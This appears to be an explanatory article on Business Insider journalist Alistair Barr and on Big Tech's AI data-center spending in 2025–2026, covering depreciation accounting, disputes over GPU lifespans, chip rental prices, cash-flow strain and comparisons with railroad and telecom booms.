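# Alistair Barr on Big Tech's AI Spending

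## Who Alistair Barr is and how AI spending appears in company accounts

Alistair Barr is a technology journalist at Business Insider, an American business news site owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. In his newsletter there, Tech Memo, he covers the largest technology companies and regularly writes about how much Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) spend on data centers and chips for artificial intelligence. The industry calls these four companies hyperscalers because they run data centers on the largest scale. By February 2026, Big Tech's spending plans had reached about $630 billion, which Angelo (2026) compared with Sweden's economic output in *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors*.

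Optimists and skeptics about AI spending mostly argue from the same published accounts. They can do so because a company can report rising profits in a quarter when it spends more cash than it takes in. Barr's subject is hard to follow without knowing the simple accounting behind this.

### Barr's career

Barr is from Great Britain and began as a financial reporter. When Business Insider, then called Insider, hired him from Bloomberg, Roush (2021) listed his earlier jobs in *Insider hires Barr as deputy tech editor* for the trade site Talking Biz News. Barr had worked for Kiplinger's, a personal finance magazine, for Bloomberg in London, and for several years at the financial news site MarketWatch. He then covered e-commerce at Reuters, technology at USA Today and Google at The Wall Street Journal. In February 2016 he returned to Bloomberg, where he led the reporters covering Apple, Amazon,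 Google and the other big American technology companies.

In June 2007, Barr won a Gerald Loeb Award, one of the highest honors in American business journalism, for the MarketWatch series "Who Are The Short Sellers?" Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. They profit when a stock falls, so they have good reason to search a company's accounts for weaknesses. In its announcement of the prize, MarketWatch (2007) stressed that the series covered both the upside and the downside of short selling. Barr was a Loeb finalist again in 2013, for scoops on Facebook's stock market listing. The 2007 award is evidence that he had studied how professional skeptics work long before they targeted AI spending, but it doesn't show whether he agrees with them about AI.

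Barr started at Insider in May 2021 as deputty technology editor. The site promoted him to global technology editor in March 2022, as Roush (2022) reported in *Barr named global tech editor at Insider*. The staff memo, which Talking Biz News printed, credited him with the site's coverage of Amazon, Meta and the gig economy companies. A few months later, in Insider's *Right now, the big trends in tech are really all about labor*, Barr described his job as overseeing the technology coverage for subscribers. He said ambitious reporters should prioritize sourcing above all, and wondered whether the United States and Europe would really make chips again. He was still global technology editor on April 30, 2025, when Roush (2025) announced his weekly newsletter in *Business Insider’s Barr to start tech newsletter*.

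His current role dates from a 2026 reorganization. On December 2, Christian Baesler, Business Insider's chief executive, told staff about layoffs and a plan to build the newsroom around "franchises", each with its own subject and a lead journalist whom readers know. In the memos published in *Business Insider layoffs* (Roush, 2026), Baesler lists "AI Insider with Ali Barr" first among the franchises already running. He is also called Ali in the 2022 memo. In his list, Baesler doesn't give Barr a job title or say whether AI Insider replaced Tech Memo or runs alongside it.

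Barr's employer, Business Insider, is cutting about a quarter of its staff after a 21% cut in May 2025, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*. Baesler attributes the layoffs to less reliable traffic from search engines and social platforms, and to AI answering more questions directly. From 2027 the company also plans to give its leading journalists a share in the value of their franchises. Barr therefore covers an industry whose products take readers away from his employer, and he may soon earn more if a publication about that industry does well. Neither fact discredits his reporting, and it is hard to say whether or how the two together would influence it.

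### What the four companies buy

A company builds an AI data center on land, preferably where there is plenty of spare electricity. It fills the building with power equipment (transformers, switchgear, backup generators) and cooling systems, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. It then installs the servers, which are the computers themselves, and the network that connects them. The expensive part of an AI server is its graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images, but they also suit AI because a GPU performs thousands of simple calculations at the same time, and AI models consist largely of such calculations.

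Companies need this equipment for two jobs. The first is training, in which engineers run huge quantities of text, images or other data through a model and gradually adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its predictions improve. This would take far too long on a single GPU, so thousands share the work. They constantly exchange results, so they sit close together on very fast networks.

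The other job is running the finished model. Each user request requires new computation, and longer requests and answers require more. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, executives said that queries in AI Mode, a conversational form of Google search, were three times as long as traditional searches, and that many now led to a follow-up question. A company pays for a training run once, but the cost of running a model rises with the number of users and how much they ask.

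About 60% of Alphabet's investment goes to servers and the other 40% to data centers and networking equipment, according to Anat Ashkenazi, the company's chief financial officer, who is quoted in the blog post *Alphabet Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026). The split matters because a server may be out of date within a few years, while land does not wear out and a building can last for decades and house several generations of servers. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Alphabet could still get some use from the buildings, but much less from the computers inside them.

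The four companies also expect to earn the money back in different ways. *The $700 billion AI bill* explains that Amazon and Microsoft spend mainly on their cloud businesses, AWS and Azure, which rent computing to other companies. Meta builds for its own use, to supply AI features to the billions of people on its apps. Google rents out computing and also runs its own AI model, Gemini. Outsiders can compare a cloud company's rental income with the cost of its servers, but Meta's return has to come through advertising and the time people spend on its apps, which is much harder to trace to particular data centers.

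### Capital expenditure, depreciation and free cash flow

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Accountants spread the cost over the asset's useful life, the number of years the company expects to use it, rather than charging it all against profit when the company pays. They do this so that a server that earns money for six years counts as a cost in all six. The charge for each year is called depreciation. The company's own management estimates useful life, and the hyperscalers have revised their estimates for servers more than once.

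Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before capital expenditure. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure, and the company can use it to pay dividends, buy back its own shares, repay debt or save.

Suppose a company pays $30 billion for servers and depreciates them evenly over six years. That amount is realistic, since Goldman (2026) reported estimates in April of more than $130 billion in capital expenditure by the four companies for a single quarter, an average of over $32 billion each. Free cash flow falls by $30 billion immediately, while profit before tax falls by $5 billion in each of the six years. At the end of the first year, the remaining $25 billion has not yet reduced profit and is on the balance sheet as an asset. Over the full six years, both measures fall by a total of $30 billion, and only the timing differs.

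In this example, the company grows by buying $30 billion of servers in the first year, $60 billion in the second and $90 billion in the third. Its older business brings in $20 billion a year, both as cash and as profit. Each $30 billion of servers earns a further $8 billion a year after electricity and staff costs, starting in the year of purchase. These figures exclude tax and interest.

| $ billion | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
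|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 20 | 28 | 44 | 68 |
| Capital expenditure | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Free cash flow | 20 | −2 | −16 | −22 |
| Depreciation | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Profit before tax | 20 | 23 | 29 | 38 |

Profit nearly doubles while free cash flow drops from $20 billion to minus $22 billion. This happens without any cheating, because the company has spent $180 billion in three years but has so far charged only $50 billion of it against profit. The other $130 billion will be charged in later years. Meanwhile, the company has to cover the three years' $40 billion shortfall with savings, loans or new shares.

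The gap comes from the growth in purchases. If the company bought nothing in the fourth year, its free cash flow would rise to $68 billion, but its profit would stay at $38 billion because the old servers would still cost $30 billion in depreciation. That charge doesn't depend on how busy the servers are. If the customers left, the company would have to keep depreciating the idle machines or write them off, which means recording the remaining cost all at once.

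Alphabet's figures for 2025 follow a similar pattern. The company spent $91.4 billion on capital expenditure that year, according to *Alphabet Q4 2025 Earnings*. Its long-lived assets rose from $184.6 billion at the end of 2024 to $261.8 billion a year later, according to the table in *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* (2026), part of its annual filing. Those totals are net of depreciation on property and equipment and include leased assets, so the comparison with capital expenditure is rough. Still, the $77 billion increase suggests that most of the year's spending had not yet been deducted from profit.

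In an August 2025 article on Morningstar's site, MarketWatch reported that Amazon's free cash flow for the latest two quarters combined was negative, and that Alphabet's and Meta's had declined over the same period. Analysts in the article also worried that Wall Street was underestimating Meta's depreciation for the following year, because Meta had the "youngest assets" of the biggest companies. Dividing the depreciation a company has charged so far on its assets by their original cost gives a rough measure of their age. For the invented company at the end of the third year, this is $50 billion out of $180 billion, or 28%. A low figure means that most of the charges are still to come, so an investor who assumes depreciation will stay at last year's level will expect too much profit.

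### Demand, repayment and lifespan

Investors may worry about whether customers want the computing that AI spending provides, whether they will pay enough for it, or whether the equipment will last long enough for the company to collect the money. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Evidence about demand is the easiest to find. Alphabet's executives said on the earnings call that the company signed more cloud deals worth over $1 billion in 2025 than in the previous three years combined, and that it ended the year winning new customers at twice the first-quarter rate. Such deals are better evidence than surveys or enthusiasm because the customers have committed to pay. But Alphabet chose which figures to present, and a count of large deals doesn't show whether they are profitable.

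Repayment depends on price and cost as well as on demand. In the example, each $30 billion of servers has to bring in $5 billion a year for six years to return its purchase price. If competition pushed the income down to $4 billion a year, the company would recover only $24 billion, even with every server in use. Shareholders also want more than their money back, because they could have earned a return on it elsewhere. For now they support the spending "up to a point", according to City AM's *Big Tech’s AI capex splurge can’t go on forever*. The average share price of the four companies has doubled since 2023, but their capital expenditure has grown faster. The doubling is weak evidence of repayment, because a share price reflects the earnings investors expect as well as those the company has already made.

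Even if the answers to the other two questions are good, the servers can still lose money if they don't last long enough. At $8 billion a year, they recover their price after three years and nine months. If they stop earning after three years, they have brought in $24 billion, the same shortfall as before, even though customers wanted them and paid well. This can happen to servers that still work, because newer chips may do the same work with so much less electricity that nobody will rent the old ones at a price worth charging. The six-year life in the accounts is management's forecast of how long the servers will stay useful, made before anyone can check it. A company that assumes a longer life reports a higher profit today from the same servers.

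## 2025: How long AI chips keep their value

In March 2025, Nvidia, which designs most of the GPUs that train and run AI models, gave investors a reason to doubt such forecasts. At its annual developer conference, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was promoting a new generation of chips, Blackwell, over the previous one, Hopper, whose best-known chip is the H100. Huang said that "when Blackwell starts shipping in volume, you couldn't give Hoppers away", as Lockwood (2025) noted in *GTC 2025 recap*. *I'm the chief revenue destroyer* (Laptop Mag, 2025) reported that the best he could say for Hopper was that it was fine in some circumstances.

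Business Insider covered the remark on March 22 in "Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang makes a joke that customers may not find funny". Best of AI's listing for the article, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang makes a joke* (2025), gives the outlet and date but no author, so it is unclear whether Barr wrote it. The article appeared more than five weeks before Business Insider's plans for his newsletter became public.

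### From the joke to the accounts

Business Insider argued that if better chips make old ones undesirable sooner, companies can't expect to use their servers for as long. They then have to depreciate the servers over fewer years, which raises the yearly charge and lowers profit.

The first step, that a better new chip shortens the old one's life, is doubtful. Huang argued for it by comparing how many tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) each generation of chips could generate per megawatt, since a data center's power supply is limited. In Lockwood's reconstruction, a megawatt of Hoppers produces 2 million tokens a second and earns over $500 million a year, while a megawatt of Blackwell systems produces 9.2 million tokens a second and earns well over $2.5 billion a year. Lockwood thought Huang's revenue figures didn't add up but that his general point still held. The Hopper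 figures imply a price of about $8 per million tokens, which would probably fall if every owner's output more than quadrupled.

The rest is arithmetic. In the earlier example, where $30 billion of servers bring in $8 billion a year, profit depends on the life that the company assumes:

| Assumed useful life | Yearly depreciation | Yearly profit before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $5 billion | $3 billion |
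| Five years | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| Three years | $10 billion | −$2 billion |

The company has paid the same $30 billion in each case, and the assumption doesn't change how long the servers earn money. If they earn for six years, they bring in $48 billion, and the total profit is $18 billion on any of these schedules. If they stop after three years, the company loses $6 billion. On the three-year schedule, it reports that loss at $2 billion a year. On the six-year schedule, it reports a profit of $3 billion a year, or $9 billion in total, and investors don't see the loss until it writes off the remaining $15 billion.

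### What Amazon and Meta did

Before Huang spoke, Amazon and Meta had both changed their estimates of how long their servers would last. In its annual report for 2024, Amazon said that from January 1, 2025 it would depreciate some of its servers and networking equipment over five years instead of six. It expected this to reduce its operating income (profit before interest and tax) by about $0.7 billion in 2025. It had also decided to retire some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024 and a further $0.6 billion in 2025. Amazon said it made both decisions because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI.

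The early retirements support Business Insider's argument more strongly than the new estimates of useful life, which are still forecasts. A company that retires a server has already decided that it no longer wants the machine.

The shorter lives cost Amazon more than it had expected. For 2025, they added $1.4 billion to depreciation and reduced net income by $1.0 billion, according to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. The forecast covered only equipment that Amazon owned at the end of 2024, while the final figure also includes equipment bought during 2025.

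In January 2025, by contrast, Meta (2025) raised the estimated life of certain servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The actual reduction was $2.92 billion, which added $2.59 billion to net income, according to the financial research company Hudson Labs. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, presented the longer lives as an efficiency gain, according to Bloomberg's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025), published in The Star. The $2.9 billion equals about 4% of Meta's operating income for 2024, so the change raised its profits but accounts for only a small share of them.

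The 2025 changes look less contradictory next to the earlier ones, which Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* lists for Amazon:

| Company and year | Change in server life | Effect on that year's depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2022 | Four to five years | $3.6 billion less (with networking equipment) |
| Amazon, 2024 | Five to six years | $3.2 billion less |
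| Amazon, 2025 | Six to five years for some | $1.4 billion more |
| Meta, 2025 | Most to 5.5 years | $2.9 billion less |

Amazon's cut only returned some servers to the lifespan it had assumed in 2023. Meta had lengthened its estimate in half-year steps from four years in early 2022, according to The Stack, while Microsoft went straight from four years to six in 2022. The companies moved in different directions in 2025 but all ended up between five and six years. CTech reported in 2026 that Meta had extended the life of some non-AI servers to seven years, so it may have begun to treat AI servers differently from others.

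Amazon also lengthened the assumed life of its heavy equipment in 2025, from ten years to thirteen, and expected this to add $0.9 billion to operating income. Calcbench's *More on Depreciation Adjustments* points out that this roughly cancels the expected cost of the server change. That might look suspicious, and companies do sometimes abuse such estimates. Calcbench gives the example of Hertz, the car rental company, which American regulators penalized in 2019 for sloppy accounting that included stretching the assumed life of its cars from 24 to 30 months. But Amazon disclosed both changes and their effects side by side, and it is hard to see why faster progress in AI should shorten the life of warehouse machinery.

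Amazon's depreciation rose mainly because it bought more servers, and much less because it shortened their assumed lives. Depreciation at AWS, its cloud business, rose 66%, from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $7.3 billion a year later, according to Hudson Labs. Sales grew 28% over the same period. The shorter server lives added only $392 million to depreciation across the whole company in the third quarter of 2025, when AWS alone recorded $5.6 billion. Business Insider was right to expect depreciation to become a burden, but so far AWS's operating margin has fallen only slightly, from 39.5% in early 2025 to 37.7% a year later.

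### Burry's estimate and Nvidia's reply

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short* for betting against the American housing market, brought the dispute to a much larger public. He accused the large cloud companies of overstating their earnings by depreciating AI hardware too slowly. He put the chips' real economic life at two to three years, while the companies use four to six. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) reports his estimate that the shorter lives would reduce the companies' earnings by a total of more than $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

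A rough calculation shows that Burry's $176 billion estimate is plausible if he is right about how long the chips last. Big Tech planned to spend about $630 billion in 2026. If 60% of that goes to servers, as at Alphabet, the companies will spend about $378 billion on them. If they buy those servers evenly through the year, depreciating them over three years instead of six would alone add nearly $160 billion of depreciation by the end of 2028. Burry made his estimate before the companies announced these plans, so it may be too low. But if the chips last five or six years, most of the $176 billion disappears.

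Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because of how long the chips have lasted and how heavily they use them. Burry disputes those schedules, so they can't settle the matter. The customers' experience with older chips is better evidence, although much of it comes from a time when new generations arrived more slowly. Both sides also have money at stake. Burry is a short seller, and Nvidia can sell more chips at higher prices if buyers expect them to last.

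Only weeks before his joke, Huang had told investors on an earnings call that old chips stay useful. He said that people were still using Nvidia's Pascal, Volta and Ampere chips, which Creative Strategies' *Nvidia 4Q25 Earnings* dates to 2016, 2017 and 2020. He could also tell customers that they should want new chips without contradicting himself, because a chip that nobody should buy today may still be worth running for a company that already owns it.

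Burry's charge is also weaker as an accusation of misconduct than as a forecast. National Law Review explains that American accounting rules treat a revised useful life as a change of estimate, which management must be able to support, not as the correction of an error. Each company must estimate how long it will use its own equipment, so Amazon and Meta can assign different useful lives to similar servers and both comply with the rules.

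The rules also allow companies to charge more of the cost in the early years, but the hyperscalers generally charge the same amount every year. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) thinks this is the real weakness in their accounts, because the chips last long enough but earn most of their money while new. Suppose the $30 billion of servers bring in $14 billion in the first year, then $12 billion, $9 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $3 billion. The total is still $48 billion, and six years is the correct life. But with depreciation of $5 billion a year, a profit of $9 billion in the first year becomes a loss of $2 billion in the sixth. A company that keeps buying more servers always has many new ones, so its profits look better than they will once its purchases slow down. This seems a more serious criticism than Burry's, because it holds even if the chips last as long as the companies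 expect.

### Why an old chip can still earn money

GPUs rarely wear out within the period in dispute. Zeoli cites records from an American supercomputing center that ran 448 Ampere-generation A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. The center replaced six cards, or 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year. The H100 record is short, but the large clouds have kept earlier chips for much longer. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 eight years after its launch, and Google retired the P100 after nine.

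The owner of a working chip has already spent the purchase price, so it makes sense to keep running the chip as long as it brings in more than its electricity, space and repairs cost. Fortune (2026) applied a stricter test, under which a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers both those costs and the purchase price, counted as yearly depreciation. A chip that covers its running costs but not its depreciation was a bad investment, but it stays in service.

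For this reason, old chips in use are weaker evidence for the companies than they may seem. Rajgopal (2026), an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that such chips prove neither that the accounting is right nor that the investment earns enough. Rajgopal also describes the lenient American rule for write-downs. A company has to write equipment down only if the cash it expects from using and eventually selling it, not discounted for time, is less than the equipment's value in the accounts. If a company's accounts value its servers at $15 billion and it expects $16 billion from them over three years, it writes off nothing, even if a buyer would pay only $10 billion today. Investors may therefore learn late that chips have lost their value.

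Scarce electricity can be a reason to replace old chips or to keep them. If an owner can put Blackwells in the same building on the same power supply, every megawatt used by Hoppers loses a lot of potential revenue, as Huang said. But Rajgopal notes that new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling. An owner who can't provide these has no better use for an old site than running the old chips. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* gives power constraints and older infrastructure as reasons why CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029.

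### Rental prices in 2026

Rental prices are a good test of these arguments because they show what customers will pay for an old chip when they could choose a new one. According to PC Gamer, CoreWeave co-founder Brannin McBee said that the company's prices for Ampere chips rose during 2025 and that its Hopper prices stayed within about 10% of where they began the year. McBee has an obvious interest in saying so, but later prices from outside the company were consistent with his account.

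An H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in September 2026, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean report that uses prices from the trading platform Ornn. Eighteen months earlier, Huang had joked that nobody would take these chips for free. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, cost $6.75 an hour, so it was the better deal only for work that it did more than about twice as fast as an H100.

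Open-weight models add to the demand for old chips because companies can download them for free and run them on rented hardware. This costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are never idle, according to *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a 2026 paper from Ornn's data business. Ornn has a commercial interest in the market the paper describes, because it sells data about it.

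The exact rent is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Even at the lower price, a chip that is busy all year brings in about $24,000. Rajgopal's examples use a chip price of $40,000, which means depreciation of about $6,700 a year over six years or $13,300 a year over three. That leaves a good deal of the rent to cover electricity, staff, idle hours and the rest of the server and building.

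High rents can also have causes that have little to do with how long chips stay useful. H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in a year while Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value from their October peak, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao. It mentions tighter credit as a possible reason for the higher rents, presumably because companies that can't borrow to buy chips have to rent them. The Korean report attributes September's increase to a shortage of new chips. If that is the main cause, old chips are valuable largely because Nvidia can't yet make enough new ones.

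That shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the week to November 28, the B300, the more expensive of the two Blackwell chips, fell to $10.85 an hour, while rental prices for the B200, H100 and H200 rose. One week of prices can't show whether a surplus will last.

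Business Insider's warning would come true if new chips became plentiful and cheap. If a new chip did four times the work of an H100 and its rent fell to $4 an hour, nobody would have reason to pay more than $1 an hour for an H100. Owners would switch off any H100 that cost more than that to run. Before that point, there would probably be falling rents, more early retirements like Amazon's, and more companies shortening the useful lives they assign to their servers.

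The H100 went on sale in September 2022, so the earliest ones have already outlasted the two to three years Burry allows. This counts against his estimate, but less than it seems to, because the companies have bought far more servers since then. When today's chips are four years old, many more chips of the same age will compete for the same customers. The first H100s will be six years old in late 2028, and servers bought in 2026 will be six years old in 2032.

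## 2026: Larger budgets, shrinking cash and fears of a bubble

The four companies planned to buy far more of these servers in 2026 than in any earlier year. Business Insider's *A New Gilded Age* puts their "AI spending splurge" at $600 billion and describes a new era of infrastructure spending. The article's listing gives no author or date, so the comparison in the title can't be attributed to Barr. The article may date from early February 2026, when the companies' plans totaled about that much.

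The Gilded Age was the period after the American Civil War when railroads and heavy industry created enormous fortunes. It takes its name from a novel that Mark Twain and Charles Dudley Warner published in 1873, the year a railroad boom ended in a financial crash. Applying the name to AI spending raises the question of whether this boom will also end in a crash.

### From $600 billion to over $720 billion

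The investment newsletter UncoverAlpha (2026) listed the February plans next to what each company had spent in 2025:

| Company | 2025 | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131 billion | $200 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion |
| Microsoft | $63 billion | Over $100 billion |

The plans add up to between $590 billion and $620 billion if Microsoft spends exactly $100 billion. Bloomberg put the total at about $650 billion the same week, compared with $359 billion in 2025 and $31 billion a decade ago, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Goldman puts the 2025 figure higher, at about $410 billion.

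Microsoft probably accounts for most of these differences. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent $294 billion in 2025, which leaves $65 billion for Microsoft if the total was $359 billion and $116 billion if it was $410 billion. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, as LPL's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* notes, and $65 billion is close to what it spent in the year to June 2025. By early 2026 it was spending much faster, at $37.5 billion in a single quarter, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*. At that rate it would spend $150 billion in a year, and adding the midpoints of the other three companies' plans gives $655 billion, close to Bloomberg's total. Some counts may also include leased equipment that others leave out. Spending of $650 billion would be 81% more than the lower total for 2025 but 59% more than the higher one.

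Bloomberg compared Big Tech's spending plans with those of 21 other large American companies, including the biggest automakers, railroads, defense contractors and wireless carriers, as well as Walmart and Exxon Mobil. According to the version on Advisor Perspectives' site (2026), analysts expect the 21 companies to spend a combined $180 billion in 2026, less than Amazon alone.

In late April the companies raised their plans again, taking the top of the range from about $670 billion to $725 billion, according to The Wealth Advisor. The total has hardly moved since then. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026) gave almost the same figure in July, and *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reported on November 3 that the four would spend more than $720 billion, nearly three times as much as two years before. Larger totals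 usually include a fifth company, often Oracle. Fortune's October figure of $828 billion is higher because it includes a fifth company, not because the original four added another $100 billion.

Some of the extra money covers higher prices rather than more computing. Meta raised its spending forecast by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion, and gave higher component prices as the main reason. Its shares fell about 6%. Suppliers gain from the higher prices. Semafor describes a Bank of America chart, popular on Wall Street that summer, showing a "generational transfer" of profits from the big technology companies to the makers of processors and memory chips.

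### Spending more cash than they earn

Capital expenditure has been growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%, according to the research group Epoch AI. At those rates, the share of operating cash spent on capital expenditure rises by more than a third each year, which can't continue for long without outside money. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle historically spent about 40% of their operating cash on capital expenditure, and the venture capitalist Tunguz expected 90% in 2026.

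That forecast was too low. A Reuters analysis, which Ghosts in the Machine's *Big Tech Spent $557BN. It Made $543BN* (2026) summarizes, found that the same five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow. This was the first time capital expenditure had exceeded operating cash flow since the data began in 2011.

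The strain had appeared company by company over the summer. In the second quarter, Google spent $1.15 on chips, land and other large purchases for every dollar of cash its business generated, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios reported in *Meta's free cash flow sinks* (2026) that Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell that quarter to its lowest level since just before the mass layoffs of its "year of efficiency". Amazon announced free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion with its third-quarter results, according to Parekh's *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (2026).

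The companies are covering the shortfall partly at their shareholders' expense and partly with debt. The five cut their share buybacks by 83%, and Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in the first nine months of the year. Alphabet has also sold new stock. Tunguz puts the hyperscalers' bond sales at an average of $20 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, $96 billion in 2025 and a projected $159 billion in 2026. Alphabet sold a bond due in 2126, the first hundred-year bond from a technology company since Motorola's in 1997.

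On October 30, the credit rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, a warning that it may lower the company's rating. S&P expects Meta to fall short by $39 billion in 2026 and $71 billion in 2027. Meta replied that S&P was underestimating how much the company could earn from AI. Outsiders will find this claim hard to check because Meta rents out little of its computing capacity.

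According to a separate Reuters analysis on Euronext's site, the companies should generate $340 billion more operating cash in 2027 than in 2025 but spend $534 billion more on capital expenditure. That would reduce their combined free cash flow by $194 billion. Tiger Brokers' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that Goldman Sachs strategists consider the usual spending forecasts for 2027 too low. If they are right, the drop will probably be larger.

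In the Financial Times' *Big Tech’s $725bn AI spending spree*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defends the build-out by comparing it with AWS, which weighed on Amazon's finances for years before it came to supply more than half of the profits. When a business grows this fast, he says, the company pays for new equipment before the equipment earns anything, and the investments look "quite attractive a couple of years after being in service".

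The arithmetic in Jassy's argument is correct, as the earlier example of the invented company shows. Amazon's results also partly support his argument. AWS's sales grew 39% in the third quarter, to $46 billion, the fastest rate in nearly five years. Its operating income grew 55%, to about $18 billion, for a margin of about 39%, slightly better than in the first quarter. But equipment that Amazon has paid for and not yet put to use doesn't reduce that margin, because depreciation begins only when the equipment goes into service.

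The spending is also becoming harder to stop. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, leases and energy, according to Bloomberg figures reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion of this. The total equals about four years of the five companies' current capital expenditure, although the two measures don't cover exactly the same things. A company can cancel next year's server order fairly easily, but it usually has to keep paying for a building it has leased or electricity it has contracted to buy.

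### Railroads, telecoms and AI

The AI build-out is already larger in dollar terms than the telecom boom of the 1990s. Quartz puts the peak of that boom at about $200 billion a year in today's money, spread over dozens of companies. Four companies now spend more than three times as much. But the railroads were far bigger relative to the economy of their time. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* estimates that matching them on that measure would take $500 billion to $700 billion a year each from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft. The total would be $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion a year, three to four times what the four hyperscalers spend now.

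Heavy spending does damage if companies build more than customers will pay for, and the damage spreads if they have built with other people's money. Jay Cooke, a banker who had sold government bonds to the public during the Civil War, tried to finance the Northern Pacific Railway the same way. He couldn't find enough buyers, and his bank's failure in September 1873 set off a panic. Fortune (2026) notes that until recently most investors took comfort that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were instead paying for AI out of their own profits.

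The record borrowing of 2026 has weakened that argument but not destroyed it. At 5% interest, $159 billion of new bonds would cost the hyperscalers about $8 billion a year. The five companies bring in roughly $720 billion of operating cash a year, about 90 times that amount. Cooke's railroad, by contrast, was selling bonds to build a line through country where it had hardly any customers yet.

Analysts estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic supply more than 70% of the AI revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to *The AI Demand Bubble*, a skeptical article in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. Ross Sandler of Barclays puts their share of Amazon's AI revenue at 73% in 2026 and 2027 and 75% in 2028. The article concludes that the big clouds may not have much of an AI business without these two companies, and that the two can pay their bills only as long as investors and lenders keep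 supplying money.

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School and former chief economist of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, considers the same two customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and reaches the opposite conclusion. She argues that their revenue growth shows that people will pay for AI, and that worries about the spending are probably overblown. The two sides disagree about where the labs' money comes from, and the evidence on this has shifted toward Wachter's view. By Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the two labs together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July.

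Even so, $100 billion is small compared with the build-out. If 60% of the $720 billion goes to servers, as at Alphabet, and the companies depreciate them over six years, the servers they buy in 2026 will add $72 billion a year in depreciation. The labs' revenue at its July level would cover that if they spent nearly three-quarters of it on computing, but it wouldn't also cover the buildings, the electricity and the servers bought in other years. The hyperscalers have other uses for the machines, such as search and advertising, but the plans make sense only if AI revenue keeps growing fast for several more years.

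Nvidia has also invested in companies that develop AI models or build data centers, and some of that money returns to Nvidia when these companies buy its chips. In the telecom boom, equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers the money to buy their equipment, and took losses when those customers failed. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* warns that if Nvidia now makes fewer circular deals, AI developers and hyperscalers may have to delay or reduce their plans. That would hurt in the short run but make sales figures a better guide to real demand.

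After the two earlier booms, trains kept running on the track of bankrupt railroads, and the optical fiber that telecom companies laid too early in the 1990s carried internet traffic years later. Dubach concludes in *AI Capex Arms Race* that useful infrastructure can still leave its original investors with heavy losses. AI servers may not stay useful to their next owner for as long, since the dispute over chip lifetimes is about whether chips last three years or six. A glut of servers would at least end sooner than a glut of fiber, because the surplus would go out of date within a few years.

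The verdict in *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs* (Nolan, November 2025) is still reasonable a year later, although the funding now looks worse and the demand considerably better.

### The fall in AI shares

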